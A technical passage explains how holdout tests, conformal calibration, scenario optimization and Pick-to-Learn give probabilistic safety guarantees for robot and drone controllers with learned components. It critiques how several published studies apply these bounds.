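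They suggest drawing new training and calibration sets until C is at most zero. This weakens the guarantee in the same way as testing ten networks and keeping whichever passes. With L = 200 and α = 0.05, C is at most zero exactly when no more than nine calibration samples violate the constraint. A design with a violation probability of 7 per cent passes about one time in ten. If every new design is equally bad, the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is about two in three. To avoid this, the engineer can limit the number of attempts in advance, divide β among them and treat the calibration step as a holdout test.

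Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a scenario program whose solution must satisfy the constraint for all K training samples. As they expected, the scenario program gave more conservative designs. They did not compare the guarantees, because the scenario program has a PAC guarantee for the original constraint, while theirs is marginal and refers to C.

The comparison reflects the effect of discarding samples more than a difference between the two approaches. In the test problem, each sample sets an upper limit on a single variable x, and the objective improves as x rises towards the relevant limits. Under the quantile constraint, the best x therefore exceeds the 24 lowest of the 500 limits and equals the next one. A scenario program with 24 discards would return the same x. Its violation probability averages 25/501, or 5.0 per cent, and this guarantee applies to the original constraint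 without any calibration samples. With no discards, the average is 1/501, or 0.2 per cent, which accounts for the conservatism.

Conformal Predictive Programming should be more useful where no such shortcut exists, since its guarantee doesn't depend on the form of the constraint. It also adapts easily to other versions of conformal prediction. In a portfolio problem where asset returns shifted after calibration, a variant that allows for the shift reached its 80 per cent target, while the basic method fell short. But in every case study, the designs that satisfy any one sample form a convex set. The robot's final position, for example, is a linear function of the commands and has to lie inside a disc. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when each sample's constraint is nonconvex, as it is for the weights of a neural controller.

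## Which guarantee fits which part of a controller with learned components

The hospital's robot now has a steering network, a network that forecasts where people will walk, and three numbers that set how much floor to keep clear. The engineer may want to make a different claim about each part, and the claim determines which method she needs.

| Claim | Method | What she obtains | What voids it |
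|---|---|---|---|
| The finished robot rarely comes too close to anything | Holdout test | An upper bound on V with confidence 1−β | Changing the robot after the test, or picking it for its result |
| The forecasts err by at most q | Conformal threshold | E[V] ≤ α, or V ≤ ε with confidence 1−β | Training the network or choosing the score on the calibration walks |
| A new run stays inside the three margins | Scenario program | V ≤ ε with confidence 1−β, known in advance from N and d | Trimming the margins by hand, or margins that alter the runs |
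| A network trained on all the data meets its requirement | Pick-to-Learn | V ≤ ε(k) after k picks, with confidence 1−β | Training further after the loop has stopped |

The steering network can go in the first or last row of the table. If the engineer can easily produce fresh runs, she can train the network by any method and test it on those runs afterwards. If she can't spare any runs for a test, she can use Pick-to-Learn.

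### Testing the finished loop

The hospital wants to know how often the robot will come within 30 cm of something, which depends on how all the parts work together. A holdout test gives the answer without any analysis of the parts. A conformal threshold adds nothing when each run is recorded only as a pass or a fail, and it can mislead, as an experiment with a simulated car shows.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) computed, for each time step, a set of states from which some command provably takes the car one step further along a safe path past three obstacles. They then trained a small network for each step to steer the car into the next set. The network only approximates the safe commands, so the proof no longer covers it. To regain some assurance, they simulated 1,000 runs around each of three starting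 points, with random disturbances. They scored each run by the total distance by which the car strayed outside a chain of safe boxes or missed the target, and every run scored zero.

At α = 0.001, the conformal threshold is the largest of the 1,000 scores, which is also zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new run is safe with 99.9 per cent confidence. But the theorem's 99.9 per cent is an average over all the thresholds that 1,000 runs could produce, and it doesn't apply specifically to the cases in which the threshold is zero. A controller that fails in one run out of 500 has about a 14 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

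As a holdout test, 1,000 clean runs support V ≤ 0.1 per cent with only 63 per cent confidence. At β = 10⁻⁶, they support V ≤ 1.4 per cent. Supporting V ≤ 0.1 per cent at that β would take 13,809 clean runs. Each run took about 0.025 seconds, so the simulator could produce them in about six minutes.

Xu and colleagues also enlarged the starting region by 10, 20 and 30 per cent and simulated 1,000 new runs for each size, again without a failure. They needed new runs because each starting region has its own V.

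### Giving a planner or verifier a limit on the error

An engineer needs an error limit q to decide how much room a route planner should leave, and a holdout test doesn't provide one. A planner, formal verifier or safety filter (a program that overrides dangerous commands) can then treat q as the largest error that will occur.

The method is simplest for a linear system, whose next state is a linear function of its present state and the command, plus a disturbance w. Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, split the state into a planned part and an error e. The command likewise has a planned part and a correction Ke, where the matrix K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error. The error then follows

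$$e(t+1)=(A+BK)\,e(t)+w(t),$$

where the matrices A and B describe the system. The planned state and command don't appear in this equation. The engineer can therefore feed recorded disturbance sequences into it, find the largest error in each run, and calibrate q before anyone plans anything. The planner then keeps the planned state at least q inside its limits.

She also has to choose K. Because all the errors depend on K, Vlahakis and colleagues used 100 sequences to choose it and another 100 to calibrate. They chose K with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best of 150 candidates.

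At α = 0.05, q was 0.58, compared with a limit of 3.16 on the size of the state. In 10,000 new simulations, the state stayed within its limit 99.11 per cent of the time and the command always did. The state's rate exceeds the required 95 per cent because an error larger than q causes a violation only when the plan is near the limit. The guarantee is marginal. With the fifth-largest of 100 errors as the threshold, the confidence that V ≤ 5 per cent is 56 per cent. Using the largest of 135 errors would raise it to 99.9 per cent.

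Their second method calibrates the disturbances instead of the errors. It finds an ellipse that contains every disturbance in a new run with probability at least 95 per cent, then computes a K and a region that the error can never leave while the disturbances stay in the ellipse. K may depend on the calibration result because the disturbances don't depend on K. All 10,000 test runs met both constraints, but the region was larger than necessary.

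Vlahakis and colleagues then calibrated the command's margin for this K on the same sequences, which had already influenced K through the size of the ellipse. Strictly, this breaks the separation they kept in the first method. The computed region also gives a valid limit on the correction Ke, so they could have used that instead.

Scenario optimization can choose the planned commands and the feedback in one convex program if the feedback responds directly to past disturbances. Vlahakis and colleagues solved such a program with 100 scenarios in 1.5 minutes. Guaranteeing V ≤ 5 per cent at β = 10⁻³ requires at least 5,739 scenarios, which would take more than an hour, whereas calibrating on 5,739 sequences took under 4 seconds. The scenario guarantee covers every variable the program optimizes, while the calibration guarantee covers only one radius, for a K that a five-minute search had already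 found on other data. Calibration does save time, since 135 sequences are enough for that radius at the same ε and β. Vlahakis and colleagues don't report which controller performs better.

Replanning during a run could invalidate the calibration. In model predictive control, the controller makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first command. If each plan started from the measured state, the error between the measured and planned states would return to zero at every step, and the calibrated errors would no longer describe the errors during the run. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) starts each plan from the state the previous plan predicted. The measured state affects only the cost the planner minimizes, so the error follows the same equation throughout the run.

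The method was tested on a linear model of an inverted pendulum, using only noisy measurements of its angle. With α = 0.1, the intended coverage was 90 per cent, and the calibrated region contained 92.3 per cent of 1,000 new error trajectories. The constraints held in 99 per cent of the runs.

### Choosing where to trust a learned policy

A scenario program suits a claim that depends on a few adjustable numbers, such as the robot's three margins. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses scenario programs to decide where a policy trained by reinforcement learning can be trusted to fly a racing drone. The drone must safely overtake an opponent on the way to a gate, and the two drones together have twelve state variables.

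Smith and colleagues draw 158 pairs of nearby starting states and simulate a flight from each state, using the same commands within each pair. They record how far apart the two flights are at each of 30 time steps. The largest of the 158 separations at a given step solves a scenario program with one variable. They then lower a flight's safety and target scores in proportion to these separations and certify the starting states from which the flight still succeeds.

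For a single step, 66 pairs would be enough at the chosen ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. But the certificate relies on all 30 separations at once, so the proof is wrong to give it the ε and β of a single step. Adding 30 separate bounds from 158 pairs, each at β/30, gives a bound on the total risk above 100 per cent. A single scenario program with 30 variables gives a bound of about 30 per cent from the same pairs.

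The engineer can solve the problem with the same data by using a different score, the largest ratio over the flight of the separation at each step to a scale fixed beforehand. This leaves only one variable, and 158 pairs give V ≤ 4.3 per cent for all 30 steps together.

When the drone is just outside the certified region, as it often is during the race, Smith and colleagues draw a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulate 158 flights from random states inside it. If any flight fails, they shrink the ball to exclude the failure and try again with a fresh batch. They leave certifying the whole procedure to future work, but a ball with V above 10 per cent passes a batch with probability at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even after 10,000 batches the chance of having accepted such a ball is below the stated 0.001.

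Outside the certified regions, a conventional planner takes over. In 500 simulated races, this combination succeeded more often than the other controllers tested. It is still too slow for a real drone, because each command took 126 milliseconds to compute on average and the drone needs one every 100 milliseconds.

### Adding up the risks of several parts

If the robot relies on several calibrated limits, a run can go wrong when any one of them fails. Calafiore gives a rule for the total risk. Let V_j be the probability that a new run exceeds limit j, and suppose that V_j ≤ ε_j with confidence 1−β_j. Then the probability V that a new run exceeds at least one limit satisfies

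$$P\Big\{V\le\sum_j\varepsilon_j\Big\}\;\ge\;1-\sum_j\beta_j .$$

The proof applies the union bound twice, once to the β_j and once to the V_j, so it holds however the errors depend on one another. Bounds on the mean violation probability also add up. Vlahakis and colleagues allow an average violation probability of 5 per cent for the state and 5 per cent for the command, so on average up to 10 per cent of runs may violate at least one of the two constraints.

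Calafiore's example uses a linear model to forecast the output of a small, slightly nonlinear simulated system over the next four steps. He draws 120 calibration tasks, each with a random starting output and random inputs, and records the forecast error at every step. At step j, he takes the error that exactly r_j of the 120 errors exceed and uses it as the half-width of an interval around the forecast. The four intervals form a tube. A planner then searches for the largest constant input that keeps the upper edge of the tube below an output limit.

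He divides a total risk of 22 per cent among the four steps in three ways. The table gives averages over 1,000 calibration sets, except for the confidence, which follows from the rule.

| Errors left out at steps 1–4 | Risk allowed at steps 1–4 | Confidence in the 22% total | Risk of leaving the tube | Planned input | Risk of exceeding the output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 93% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
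| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5.5% each | 91% | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 93% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The last steps restrict the planner most because the output climbs towards its limit. Allowing more risk at those steps narrows the tube, so the planner can use an input almost 50 per cent larger than in the third row.

The risk of leaving the tube is about 6 per cent, much less than 22 per cent. One reason for the gap is that a single bad run may leave several intervals, and the rule counts it each time. The rule also requires a separate confidence level for each step, although all the steps use the same 120 tasks.

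A ranking argument gives a better bound on the mean, E[V]. A new task leaves the tube only if its error at some step is among the r_j+1 largest of the 121 errors at that step. Summed over the steps, r_j+1 comes to 10 for all three tubes, so E[V] ≤ 10/121, or 8.3 per cent.

The PAC bound also improves if the tasks are independent and the errors continuous. Suppose the engineer sets the first interval, removes the r₁+1 tasks with the largest errors at that step, sets the second interval from the remaining tasks, and so on. Each interval is an ordinary conformal threshold for the tasks that remain, and together the four give V a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 111. Her tube is never wider than Calafiore's, because removing tasks can only lower the later thresholds. So for his tube,

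$$P\{V>\varepsilon\}\;\le\;B(9;120,\varepsilon).$$

At the confidence in the first row, this bounds V at 12 per cent instead of 22. The 9 is r+d−1, with r = 6 errors left out and d = 4 thresholds, just as in a scenario program with six discards and four variables. If the engineer can accept a bound of 22 per cent, she can leave out 16 errors instead of six and get a narrower tube.

Calafiore also tried a single joint score, the largest error over the four steps. This gave a slightly tighter tube, but its width is the same at every step, so the engineer can no longer shift risk between steps.

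A joint score is almost unavoidable over long horizons. Vogel and colleagues need error regions for 120 steps at a total risk of 10 per cent. Dividing that risk equally would allow 0.083 per cent per step, and a finite threshold would require at least 1,199 calibration sequences. Instead, they use 250 sequences to estimate the typical size and direction of the error at each step, and another 500 to calibrate one scaled score.

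Calafiore's rule is still needed when the parts have no samples in common. The hospital's engineer might measure the camera's error in a laboratory, the forecast error in the corridors and the steering error in a simulator. If she wants a total risk of 1 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶ and divides both equally among the three parts, she needs 4,467 samples for each threshold. If every run recorded all three errors, 1,905 runs would be enough for three thresholds, or 1,375 for one joint score. But with separate certificates, she only has to recalibrate the camera's limit after replacing the camera, provided the new one doesn't affect the other errors.

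### Samples that share a cause

Exchangeable samples are enough for the bounds on the mean of V, but the PAC bounds of all four methods assume i.i.d. samples. Calafiore introduces his tube with exchangeable calibration tasks, but the confidence levels in the table depend on the Beta distribution and therefore on independence, which his simulated tasks satisfy.

Recorded data often fail both conditions. Suppose the hospital's staff record 20 runs a day for 30 days, and all the runs on one day share the same lighting and floor polish. A run on a new day is not exchangeable with these 600 runs, because each of them shares a day with 19 others and the new run shares a day with none of them.

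If the engineer treats the 600 runs as independent and uses the largest error as her threshold, she gets V ≤ 2.3 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, the runs on each day are nearly identical and she has only 30 independent samples. The bound should then be 37 per cent.

She can avoid this mistake by treating each day as one sample and scoring it by its largest error. If conditions vary independently from day to day, the 30 scores are i.i.d. The chance that a new day contains any run above the threshold is then at most 3.2 per cent on average, and at most 37 per cent with confidence 1−10⁻⁶. She needs more days to improve these figures, because extra runs on the same days don't add samples.

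Vogel and colleagues treat each whole disturbance sequence as one sample, so the disturbances within it can depend on one another from step to step.

### A simulator that is slightly wrong

Suppose that in simulation, the robot's largest deviation from its route exceeds x centimetres with probability e^(−x/5). A margin of 23 cm has V = 1 per cent. On the real floor, the wheels slip more and every deviation is 20 per cent larger, so the probability becomes e^(−x/6) and the same margin has V = 2.2 per cent.

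This is true whether the 23 cm came from a scenario program or from conformal calibration, and simulating more runs wouldn't change it.

A robust version of either method adds an assumption about how large the gap can be. One measure is the total variation distance ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to the same event. By definition,

$$V_{\text{real}}\;\le\;V_{\text{sim}}+\rho .$$

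In this example ρ is 6.7 per cent, so the bound is 7.7 per cent, more than three times the true value. Widening the margin cannot bring the bound below 6.7 per cent.

The engineer can do much better if she knows how the gap affects each run. If real deviations are at most 20 per cent larger than simulated ones under the same disturbances, she multiplies the margin by 1.2, which makes it 27.6 cm, and V is again at most 1 per cent. She needs measurements from the real robot to establish the 20 per cent bound, because the simulator can't provide it.

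She could also calibrate the margin directly on real runs, which is most practical when only one number is left to set. At ε = β = 0.01, setting a single threshold requires 459 real runs. She can still use the simulator to train the network and choose the score.

A guarantee obtained in a deliberately harsh simulator doesn't formally apply to milder conditions. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, disturbances ranged up to three times the limits they set for the problem. This probably makes their results cautious, but the guarantee applies only to disturbances drawn from the wider range.

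### A controller that changes the states it meets

Even with a perfect simulator, using a calibrated limit can make it wrong by changing the robot's route. Suppose 2 per cent of the calibration runs go through a dim side corridor, where the camera's estimate of the robot's position is wrong by more than q in half of those runs. Elsewhere the error never exceeds q, so V is 1 per cent. The planner then adds q to every safety distance, which often makes the main corridor too narrow. It therefore sends the robot through the side corridor in 40 per cent of runs, and V rises to 20 per cent.

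Margins from a scenario program would fail in the same way if the robot strayed further from its route in the dim corridor, because their samples also record where the robot went before the engineer installed the new limit.

She can allow for changes in how often the robot meets each situation if she knows how large they might be. If no situation becomes more than Λ times as common as it was during calibration, and the errors in each situation stay the same, V can grow by at most a factor of Λ. Here Λ is 20, so she would have to calibrate at ε = 0.05 per cent to guarantee 1 per cent after the change. At β = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 27,600 runs, compared with 1,375 for calibrating at ε = 1 per cent.

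Calafiore's planning example has a mild form of this problem. He calibrates the tube on random starting outputs and random inputs, but the planner always starts from an output of 0.1 and chooses its input by optimization. The linear model leaves out a term proportional to the output times the input, so its error depends on the input the planner chooses. Near an output of 0.1 this term is tiny, and the output rarely exceeded its limit. If the output started at 2 and the input were at its maximum of 1, the missing term would shift the first forecast by 0.24, three times the standard deviation of the noise.

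Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold for the states they sampled, which may not be typical of those the drone meets in flight. Up to 10 per cent of the sampled states may be unsafe, and these could all lie close to the opponent, where the drone has to fly to overtake.

In Zieglmeier and colleagues' controller, the difficulty lies in the forecasts. The controller predicts the output by combining recorded trajectories, and it chooses new weights for every plan. These weights also scale the noise in the recordings, which contributes to the forecast error. Adding scenarios changes the plans, and with them the weights and the errors, so errors stored earlier may no longer be typical. The adaptive variant keeps collecting new errors during operation. This helps the controller follow the change, but its buffer then mixes errors from different periods, while the scenario bound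 assumes they all come from one distribution.

Vogel and colleagues avoid the problem because nothing the planner chooses appears in their error equation, but this works only if the real system is linear. The hospital's engineer can apply a similar idea by randomly sampling only what the robot can't influence, such as its starting position, the sensor noise and the places people want to reach. The simulator then runs the finished controller and computes everything else, including how people react to the robot. If the robot often takes the dim corridor, the test runs will go there just as often, and a holdout test will count the resulting violations.
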